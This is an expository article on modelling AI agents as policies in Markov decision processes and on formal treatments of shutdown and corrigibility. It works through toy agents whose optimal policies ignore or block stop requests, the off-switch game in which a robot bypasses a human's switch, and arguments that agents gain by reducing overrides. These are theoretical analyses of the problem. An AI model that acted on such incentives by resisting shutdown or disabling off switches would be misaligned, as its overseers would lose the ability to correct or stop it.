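# Modelling AI agents as policies in Markov decision processes

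## Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the world is in some state and a decision maker takes an action. The decision maker then receives a number called the reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Operations researchers, economists and ecologists use MDPs. In artificial intelligence, they are the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a program by trial and error, using rewards.

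Much of the theory about whether an AI agent would resist shutdown is based on Markov decision processes. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) identify the agent with its policy, a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The mathematics leaves out everything else about the agent, including its code and any motives it might have. This simplicity makes it possible to prove theorems, but it also means that a conclusion about "the agent" may really come from the states, rewards and probabilities that somebody chose when defining the problem. Readers need to check the definitions carefully to tell where a conclusion comes from.

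### The parts of the model

Gunter and colleagues write an MDP as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over next states if the reward depends on those too. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The MDP is finite if $S$ and $A$ are finite.

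The Markov property is the assumption, built into the form of $P$, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The current state must therefore include everything about the past that matters for predicting the future. This constrains the modeller's choice of state more than it constrains the world. For example, if an old battery drains faster than a new one, charge level alone is not a good enough state, but charge level and age together may be.

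A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state, and stationary if the rule stays the same from step to step. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones shrunk by powers of the discount factor:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. If rewards are bounded, any $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

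The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. There is one such linear equation per state, so we can find the value of a given policy by solving a linear system. Jamieson, in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, proves that the system has exactly one solution whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

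To find the best achievable values, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The maximum makes it nonlinear, but it too has exactly one solution in a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1. An agent that always takes an action attaining the maximum follows an optimal policy. Most of the later theory relies on a result that Jamieson states as a theorem: a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The same policy is best from every starting state, and no policy that randomizes or uses memory of the past can improve on it. There may be several optimal policies when actions tie. A near-optimal policy is one whose expected return from every state is within a stated margin of the best possible.

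A policy combined with an MDP yields a Markov chain, which is a random process with no decisions left in it. Once $\pi$ has fixed the probability of each action, averaging over actions gives the probability of moving from any state to any other:

$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The reward function does not appear in this formula, so whether the process ever reaches a given state, and how long it takes, depend only on the policy and the transition function. Rewards matter for explaining how a policy came about or for judging how good it is.

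### A machine that receives stop requests

For example, an agent may be in one of three states: Work, Requested or Off. In Work it does something useful, and occasionally somebody asks it to stop, which moves it to Requested. It can then comply and go to Off, or ignore the request and return to Work. Off is an absorbing state, meaning that the process never leaves it. This is the most common way to represent shutdown.

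| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | work | 1 | Work with probability 0.9, Requested with probability 0.1 |
| Requested | comply | 0 | Off |
| Requested | ignore | 0 | Work |
| Off | (none) | 0 | Off |

There are only two deterministic policies. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equation gives the value of each in a few lines.

Suppose the agent complies. Off is worth 0, so Requested is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, and

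$$V(\text{Work}) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.9\,V(\text{Work}) + 0.1 \times 0\,] = 1 + 0.81\,V(\text{Work})$$

which gives $V(\text{Work}) = 1/0.19 = 5.26$.

Suppose instead that it ignores every request. Requested is then worth $0.9\,V(\text{Work})$, because it costs one unpaid step before work resumes, and

$$V(\text{Work}) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.9\,V(\text{Work}) + 0.1 \times 0.9\,V(\text{Work})\,] = 1 + 0.891\,V(\text{Work})$$

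which gives $V(\text{Work}) = 1/0.109 = 9.17$, and 8.26 for Requested.

Ignoring the request is the optimal policy. In Requested, ignoring has a value of 8.26 and the alternative has a value of 0, and under the Bellman optimality equation the agent takes the action with the larger value. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each request to decide whether to ignore it would have a value of 6.69 in Work. This is between the values of the two deterministic policies, which is consistent with the theorem on deterministic policies.

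Value iteration finds the answer without listing policies, which matters when there are more than two. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and repeats with the resulting values. The value of Work rises to 1, then 1.81, then 2.55, and approaches 9.17. The largest error across the states falls by at least 10% each round.

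Under compliance, the machine works for ten steps on average, spends one step in Requested, and then, with probability 1, reaches Off and stays there. Under the other policy, it never reaches Off and spends ten elevenths of its time working. Changing the rewards would not change either Markov chain.

The conclusion that ignoring requests is better depends entirely on the rewards. The table gives Off a reward of 0 per step. If that reward were 0.95, Off would be worth 9.5 in total, more than the 9.17 that an agent that ignores requests can get from work, and the optimal policy would be to comply. The optimal policy changes when the reward for Off is about 0.917 per step. Making the agent more short-sighted does not change the optimal policy here, because with Off at 0, any future work is worth more than being off, whatever the positive discount factor.

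Richard Bellman developed the theory of dynamic programming at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s to study what he called multi-stage decision processes. Its applications included factory planning, inventories and the replacement of worn equipment. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions, then observed that a rule giving the decision "in terms of the current state of the system" is enough, so the whole sequence isn't needed in advance. Failing machines were among the theory's first subjects. One of the paper's examples is a gold-mining machine that each use may damage beyond repair, putting it in what is now called an absorbing state. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) considered when to inspect, repair or replace a machine with several hidden sources of failure, whose state was the number of items produced since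 the last check on each. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) credited a book by Howard with solving the discounted version of the problem.

### Continuous states and actions

States and actions can also be continuous. A robot arm's states are described by its joint angles and speeds, and its actions by the voltages on its motors, all of which are real numbers. For such a system, tables become functions and sums become integrals.

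In place of a probability for each next state there is a transition density $p(x' \mid x, a)$, and the probability that the next state lands in some interval is the area under the density over that interval. If the state is a position $x$, the action a push $a$, and a gust of wind adds a normally distributed error, then $p(x' \mid x, a)$ is a bell curve centred on $x + a$. A policy likewise becomes a density over real-valued actions, for instance a bell curve whose centre depends on $x$. Any single exact action then has probability zero. Questions about what the agent does have to concern ranges: the chance that it pushes harder than some limit, say. The Bellman equation keeps its shape:

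$$V^\pi(x) = \int \pi(a \mid x)\Big[R(x,a) + \gamma \int p(x' \mid x,a)\,V^\pi(x')\,dx'\Big]da$$

Bellman's 1957 paper already contains an equation of this kind, with an integral over a continuous state space as well as a sum over a finite one. A density cannot describe a deterministic transition, which puts all its probability on a single point. The general theory therefore uses stochastic kernels, which assign a probability to each measurable set of next states and cover both cases. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2015) defines both transitions and policies as stochastic kernels.

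The best-known continuous example has a closed-form solution. The state is a number $x$, and the action is a number $a$ that moves the state deterministically to $x' = x + a$. Each step has cost $x^2 + a^2$, which penalises both distance from zero and large actions. The aim is to minimise the total undiscounted cost, where cost is negative reward.

Guess that the lowest possible total cost from $x$ has the form $k x^2$ for some constant $k$. The optimality equation is then

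$$k x^2 = \min_a \big[\,x^2 + a^2 + k(x + a)^2\,\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $2a + 2k(x + a) = 0$, so $a = -\frac{k}{1+k}\,x$. Putting this back into the equation leaves

$$k = 1 + \frac{k}{1+k}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k^2 - k - 1 = 0$$

The positive solution is the golden ratio, $k = 1.618$, and the best policy is $a = -0.618x$. Each step removes about 62% of the remaining distance to zero. From $x = 10$, the state moves to 3.82, 1.46, 0.56 and so on, for a total cost of 161.8. The total cost would be 200 for jumping straight to zero and 166.7 for halving the distance at each step. Doing nothing would add 100 to the total cost at every step forever.

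Here, then, the best policy is again deterministic, again depends only on the current state, and is again best from every starting point. Not everything carries over so smoothly. The quadratic equation has a second root, $k = -0.618$, which also solves the optimality equation. It corresponds to a policy that pushes the state away from zero ever faster, and one has to throw it out by hand, on the ground that a sum of squares cannot be negative. In a finite discounted MDP this cannot happen. (The missing discount and the unbounded costs are to blame for it, rather than continuity as such.)

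When actions are continuous, a best action may not exist. For example, if an agent in a single state can pick any number strictly below 1 and receives that number as its reward, there is always a better choice. Bellman saw the problem in 1954 and wrote his equations for continuous processes with a supremum, the least upper bound on what is achievable, until he could show that some policy attains it. Near-optimal policies still exist in such cases, which is one reason to state theorems about them.

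The integrals also need technical conditions to be well defined. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023), for example, requires the states, the actions and the set of permitted state–action pairs to be Borel sets, a class that includes practically any set one could describe in an application. If rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1, the action sets are closed and bounded, and rewards and transitions vary continuously, then some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, as in the finite case.

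The practical alternative is to divide the continuous space into a fine grid and use the finite theory. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* gives error bounds for such approximations. Gunter and colleagues, whose theorems on near-optimal policies are for finite MDPs, expect a discrete treatment to suffice for most applications. However, the grid can become very large, since a hundred points for each of six joint angles already makes $10^{12}$ states.

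### When the agent cannot see the state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the agent knows exactly which state it is in. It keeps the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP and adds a set of observations, with a probability for each observation in each state. State transitions still satisfy the Markov property, but the agent has to act on the observations it receives instead of the state itself.

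Suppose the machine above has a faulty request light. It comes on with probability 0.95 in Requested, and by mistake with probability 0.05 in Work. If the machine always starts in Work, a light at the first step is certainly a false alarm. One step later, the same light indicates a real request with probability $0.095/(0.095 + 0.045)$, or 68%. The observation is identical in both cases, so an agent that acts on the present observation alone ignores useful information about the past.

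We therefore need a broader kind of policy. *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming* (He and Cevher, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A stationary policy is one fixed function of the current state, a Markov policy may use a different function of the state at each time step, and a history-dependent policy may use the full record of observations and actions up to the present. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) starts from the history-dependent case and includes past rewards in the history. It treats the ordinary MDP as the special case in which the observation is the state and the Markov property makes the rest of the history redundant.

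A corridor of three cells shows how partial observability changes which policies are best. The goal is the middle cell, the two end cells look identical, and the agent can step left or right, staying put if it hits a wall. A memoryless agent that always steps right reaches the goal in one step from the left end but never reaches it from the right end, and the reverse holds for one that always steps left. No memoryless policy is therefore best from both ends. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) contrasts partially observable problems, where this is generally the case, with ordinary MDPs. Choosing a direction by coin toss at each step reaches the goal from either end in two steps on average. An agent that remembers its history does better, because it can step right and then, if it is not at the goal, step left, which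 takes at most two steps. The paper also proves that a memoryless policy may need randomness only where the observation does not identify the state, as in the corridor's end cells.

An agent can also track the probability of each hidden state and act on those probabilities, which turns the POMDP into a much larger MDP.

### Three uses of the word "policy"

Arguments about AI agents use "policy" in three senses. All three refer to the same mathematical object, a table or function of action probabilities, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

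An *optimal policy* is the solution to a maximisation problem, so it can only be defined relative to a reward function. Once an MDP has been specified, an optimal policy exists mathematically whether or not any machine runs it. Theorists use optimal and near-optimal policies to model very capable agents. Gunter and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that the description holds for any architecture, but they concede that near-optimal agents for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist. They think such agents are more realistic in confined settings such as chess.

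A *trained policy* is the policy a learning procedure has produced when it stops. In reinforcement learning, the reward function guides that procedure, but the resulting policy can be far from optimal, especially in states that training rarely reached. If the machine above trained in five-step episodes, each starting in Work, about two thirds of them would include no request. With few enough episodes, the agent's behaviour in Requested could still be determined by its arbitrary starting values.

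Not all training uses a reward directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to make decisions by having it predict the text of example runs, minimising an ordinary prediction error with no reward term. The reward affected training only indirectly, because the examples came from policies that were optimal for a stated reward function. A model trained to imitate people would not depend on a stated reward function even indirectly. The claim that a trained policy needs a reward function is therefore true of reinforcement learning, the usual case in this literature, but only loosely true of other kinds of training.

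A *descriptive policy* records how a fixed system responds to its inputs. For example, a thermostat heats below 19 degrees and not otherwise, and a relay cuts the power whenever a stop button closes the circuit. Describing a system this way requires no reward function, because it involves no claim that the system maximises anything. In one half of their paper, Gunter and colleagues treat language models this way, as fixed functions from inputs to output probabilities, and they count it an advantage that they don't have to guess a reward.

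In the three-state machine, the rule "ignore the request" could be the optimal policy for the rewards in the table, the policy that training happened to produce, or a description of a machine whose stop button has a broken wire. All three give the same Markov chain, and hence the same zero probability of ever reaching Off. But if the reward for Off changes to 0.95, the optimal policy switches to compliance at once, the trained policy switches only if training resumes and succeeds, and the machine with the broken wire still ignores the request. Predicting how an agent will act in a new MDP from how it acted in an old one therefore requires knowing which sense of "policy" applies.

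Looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal does not help, because one always exists. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the one with the broken wire.

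## How shutdown is represented

An MDP has no built-in representation of shutdown, so the modeller has to add one, commonly in one of five ways. Each requires a decision that can affect whether the optimal agent resists, accepts or seeks shutdown.

| How shutdown enters the model | What the modeller has to decide |
|---|---|
| An absorbing state | The reward per step after stopping |
| The end of all observations | Whether the other rewards are positive or negative |
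| A safe set | Which states count as safely stopped |
| A request or button | What the agent can do to make a request more or less likely |
| Another player's move | What the human knows, and how often the human makes mistakes |

### An absorbing state with a chosen reward

In the three-state machine described earlier, Off paid nothing and the optimal policy was to ignore every request. Let Off pay $r$ per step instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, being off is worth $r/(1-0.9) = 10r$. Complying takes one unpaid step, so in Requested it is worth $0.9 \times 10r = 9r$. Ignoring is still worth 8.26 there, so the machine complies when

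$$9r > 8.26, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > 0.917$$

Now give the machine a switch that it can use from Work, also at the cost of one unpaid step. Switching off at once is worth $9r$. The alternative is to work for one more step and then stop, by complying if a request has come and by using the switch if not. That is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9r = 1 + 8.1r$. Switching off at once is better when

$$9r > 1 + 8.1r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > 1.111$$

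If one more step of work does not pay, further steps do not pay either, because the machine faces the same comparison each time.

The machine therefore ignores shutdown requests when $r$ is below 0.917 and switches itself off unasked when $r$ is above 1.111. It works until somebody asks it to stop, and then stops, only when $r$ is between these values.

The window is narrow because it depends on two small costs. Ignoring a request costs a step's pay, so an agent that ignores requests earns slightly less than one that works without interruption. Switching off also costs a step's pay, which slightly discourages stopping early. If these moves took no time, both thresholds would be exactly 1, the reward for a step of work, and there would be no window. For a discount factor $\gamma$ and a probability $q$ of a request at each working step, the same algebra gives

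$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma q} < r < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The window shrinks as the agent becomes more patient and requests become rarer. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one request per hundred steps, it runs from 0.990 to 1.010, so the designer would have to know the value of a step of work to within about 1%. In most real tasks that value also changes from state to state, so a fixed $r$ that is right in one state could be wrong in the next.

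Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a more general negative result, that no single reward function satisfies all five of these requirements across a certain class of POMDPs: the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from asking, does not bring about its own shutdown, builds only successors that also comply, and otherwise does its job. In that class, Off is an absorbing state with a reward of 0, some catastrophic states carry positive rewards, and the agent has an action that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Tampering yields more reward than anything else the agent could do and stopping yields none, so an optimal agent tampers. The theorem does not rule out a window like the one above in a model that has no tampering action.

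### The end of all observations

A modeller might try to avoid choosing $r$ by having the agent's experience stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study this approach in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI works with histories instead of states. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. For example, if the possible percepts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent dies at that step with probability 0.1. After death, the agent receives no percepts and takes no actions.

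Representing shutdown as the end of observations still implicitly assigns it a reward, because it is equivalent to an Off state with $r = 0$. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value as it would in a modified environment where the missing probability leads to an absorbing death state with a reward of 0. The values are equal because neither a history that stops nor a state whose reward is always 0 adds anything more to the return.

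Two further theorems describe an optimal agent that knows its environment and receives bounded rewards. If the rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has nonzero value. If the rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

When death is modelled as the end of the history, adding a constant to all rewards can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. No reward follows death, so its value stays at zero while the other rewards change. This reversal cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, because adding $c$ to every reward, including the reward for Off, raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy and leaves the ranking of policies the same.

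In the three-state machine, adding $c$ to every reward except the one for Off has the same effect on behaviour as lowering $r$ by $c$. The original table had $r = 0$, so subtracting 1 from all the other rewards is equivalent to setting $r = 1$. This value is inside the window, so the machine works until somebody asks it to stop. Subtracting 2 is equivalent to setting $r = 2$, and the machine switches itself off immediately. The job and the transition function are the same in all three cases.

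Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a tripwire, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own right. Gunter and colleagues consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its work.

An agent that does not know its environment also has trouble estimating its risk of death, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it gives equal odds to two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10% risk of death at each step. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, and after twenty steps they are about 1 to 8. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the course of action AIXI takes, its estimate of the risk goes to zero with probability 1,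 whatever the true risk is. It may still expect to die from actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

Hutter has since questioned whether missing probability should mean death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as ignorance is just as natural. On this reading, a hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and the agent does not know what comes next. They examine an agent that then assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives zero reward forever, so the values are the same as when missing probability means death.

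If the lowest reward is not 0, the two interpretations can lead to different behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but half the time ends the interaction before giving it. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If missing probability means ignorance and the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, 1, for every missing step, always choosing the risky action is worth 4/3, while always choosing the safe one is still worth 1.

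### Terminal states and time limits

Programmers who train agents by reinforcement learning usually divide training into episodes and reset the simulator after a fixed number of steps. An episode can also end because something happened in the simulated world, such as a robot falling over. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of ending mean different things, although standard benchmark environments reported both to the agent in the same way.

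The difference matters for the many learning methods that use bootstrapping, which means updating the estimate of a state's value towards a target made up of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At a true terminal state the target is the reward alone, because nothing follows. At a time limit the task would have continued, so leaving out the next state's value treats the agent as if it had entered an absorbing state with zero reward. If the three-state machine is still in Work when a five-step episode runs out, the correct target for its last step under the policy of ignoring requests is $1 + 0.9 \times 9.17 = 9.26$, but treating the reset as terminal gives a target of 1.

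How to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, the state should include the remaining time, because the Markov property fails without it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump just before time runs out, which the agent cannot learn without knowing how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner should still bootstrap from the next state's value when the limit ends an episode.

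Three agents trained on the same small grid, which had one goal worth 50, another worth 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The standard agent headed for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time. The second agent knew the remaining time and stayed where it was in those cases. The third treated the limit as non-terminal and learned to head for the more valuable goal.

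The effect also appears in larger systems. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that knew it had 300 steps learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. Another agent, trained in episodes of only 200 steps with the limit treated as non-terminal, learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) likewise found that treating time limits as non-terminal significantly improved performance, particularly on two simulated walking tasks where agents often reached the limit. According to the paper, researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Learning about shutdown from how a trained agent treats the end of an episode therefore requires knowing how the training code handled endings.

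### A safe set

Gunter and colleagues have the modeller select a set of states that the agent cannot leave and count them as safe, without attaching any particular reward to being off. In these states, the agent may have shut itself off, handed control to people for the rest of the run, or taken some other irreversible step. The modeller can also add conditions, for example that the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment, or that it do so without creating remote subagents, though Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the creation of subagents may be hard to quantify.

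A safe set provides a way to score a policy, either by its probability of reaching the set or by how long it takes on average. Choosing the set does not change the rewards or transitions, so it does not affect which policies are optimal. The paper's theorems mainly address whether a good score carries over to a slightly different MDP.

An agent can score well even if it often resists shutdown. For example, if the three-state machine ignores each request with probability 0.9, it ignores nine requests on average before accepting one, but it still reaches Off with probability 1. This takes 110 steps on average, compared with 11 for the compliant machine. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

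Adding a deadline, which requires a clock in the state, helps only in part. If only runs that reach Off within 20 steps count as safe, the compliant machine succeeds 86% of the time. It fails in the other 14% because the first request came too late or had not come by the deadline. A score based only on the final state and the time therefore can't be used to tell an agent that refuses to stop from one that nobody has asked to stop.

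Nayebi constructs the set from the transition function. It contains every state that results when the agent shuts itself off, or when the agent waits and the human turns it off. The off switch works in a given state if waiting and then receiving the human's command leads to a state in this set. One can therefore check whether an action has damaged the switch, even if nobody ever uses the switch.

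### Requests the agent can influence

In the original three-state machine, requests come with probability 0.1 per working step whatever the agent does. A more realistic model lets the agent affect that probability. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must cross a grid to reach a target, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables requests. With no special provision for shutdown, the optimal policy is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If the designer penalises or forbids refusal, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent deliberately triggers requests.

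Adding two actions to the Work state of the three-state machine reproduces this pattern. *Block* takes one step without reward and prevents all future requests, after which the machine receives a reward of 1 per step forever. *Provoke* takes one step without reward and leads directly to Requested. The machine receives no reward in Off, but the designer may offer a one-off reward for complying.

| Designer's rule | Best policy | Its value in Work | Value of alternatives |
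|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, refusal allowed | Ignore requests | 9.17 | Block: 9.00; comply: 5.26 |
| No payment, refusal forbidden | Block requests | 9.00 | Comply: 5.26 |
| Payment of 15 for complying | Provoke a request, then comply | 13.50 | Wait for a request, then comply: 12.37 |
| Payment of 10 for complying | Work until asked, then comply | 10.00 | Ignore: 9.17; block or provoke: 9.00 |

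The last row is an example of utility indifference, a method Armstrong proposed in 2010. On shutdown, the agent receives a reward equal to what it would have received without the request. Here that reward is 10, the value of working forever without interruption. Any reward between 8.26 and 12.35 would produce the same behaviour in this machine, but at 10 the value of Work no longer depends on how likely requests are.

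The reward that exactly compensates an agent for shutdown is harder to find outside a toy example. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) notes that this reward is not trivial to compute, that the agent must receive it in the right states, and that too little changes nothing while too much can backfire. Even with the exact amount, the agent has no reason to spend a step repairing a broken shutdown button, because it neither loses from a shutdown request nor gains from being able to receive one. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists this among the known weaknesses of utility indifference, along with the possibility that the agent creates subagents that do not obey.

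Hudson proposes a different reward, which scores each action by its value under the original goal if the agent refused all requests, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. In the grid, going straight to the target scores best because the detour only wastes time, and the bonus makes accepting a request better than refusing it. The argument fails if the agent can disable requests without lowering its score, because the reward then gives it no reason not to.

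Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should be free to cause shutdown requests. Thornley, whose theorems about shutdown buttons come later, requires an agent to shut down when somebody presses the button and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a more general shutdown request. It drops the ban on causing one, since an agent that encourages its own shutdown may be desirable if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. It also ties the requirements to specified circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. On that view, the machine in the table's third row is at fault for provoking a request because it does so for the money.

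Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, generalises the incentive to block. An agent with a settled goal, almost whatever that goal is, can expect to achieve less of it if people might override the agent, so it gains by making an override less likely. In the three-state machine, if the machine must comply and Off gives no reward, the value of Work is 5.26 when the chance of a request is 10% per step, 6.90 when it is 5%, and 10 when it is zero. An agent can reduce this chance without harming anyone, since persuading people not to ask works as well as disabling a button. Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not enough to predict behaviour. The argument also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected by an override, and without that assumption the conclusion can reverse.

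### Another player's move

A shutdown request can be useful to the agent if it contains information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a human and a robot. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

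Let the action be worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, with being off worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$$

A human who knows the action's value and never makes a mistake allows it only when it is good, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. The difference of 0.4 is the expected harm the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

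If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, good actions go ahead with probability $1-p$ and bad ones with probability $p$. Deferring is worth

$$1.2(1-p) - 0.4p = 1.2 - 1.6p$$

This equals 0.8 at $p = 0.25$. With a less reliable human, the robot does better to bypass the switch and act.

The 25% threshold holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally common. If the human's only mistake is stopping good actions, deferring stops being better than acting when the human does so a third of the time. Deferring is never worse than acting if the human errs only by allowing bad actions, because even a human who approves everything just lets the robot do what it would have done anyway. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

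The robot's uncertainty is essential too. If it is certain that the action is worth +2, deferring to a perfect human is worth 2, the same as acting, and the slightest chance of a mistake makes acting better. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of deferring over the next best option as

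$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value increases, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the human is more discerning, and less reason when it has a strong prior opinion. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value.

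The game also helps explain why the three-state machine resists. If the human presses the switch at random half the time, whatever the action is worth, deferring is worth only 0.4, and the robot should act. Requests in the three-state machine also come with the same probability whether or not the machine's work is useful, so they are no evidence that stopping would be better. In the original game, the robot has reason to defer because the human's choice depends on the action's value, which matters to the robot but is hidden from it. This does not require a second player, because once the human's decision rule is fixed, the robot faces a POMDP in which the action's value is the hidden state and the human's choice is evidence about it.

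Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's choice is the only source of this information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine does. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The payoffs for running it are:

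| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the expected payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. So in the best joint plan the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

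Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer in optimal play if its own observations add nothing to the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. In other cases, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less. Adding one message to the set the assistant can send can change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if it can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. In the file-deletion example, if the assistant could tell the human the type of code, the human could run it exactly when it was compatible, for an expected payoff of 2.

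In these examples, the assistant avoids the off switch because doing so benefits the person, not to protect goals of its own. The model is limited to a single decision in which the human is rational and consulting them has no downside. The examples show that how often an agent defers is a poor measure of whether it is serving its user.

Nayebi obtains deference in an adapted version of the same game by rewarding it directly. The assistant has five separate utilities, and the one with the greatest weight gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh this, so every optimal policy waits, regardless of what either side knows. This avoids the surprises in the original game, but deference is now an assumption about the assistant's utilities rather than a consequence of wanting to help. Nayebi also proves that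 deference and benefit are logically independent, so a policy can meet the shutdown requirements and do harm on average, or violate them and do good.

### Shutdown instructability

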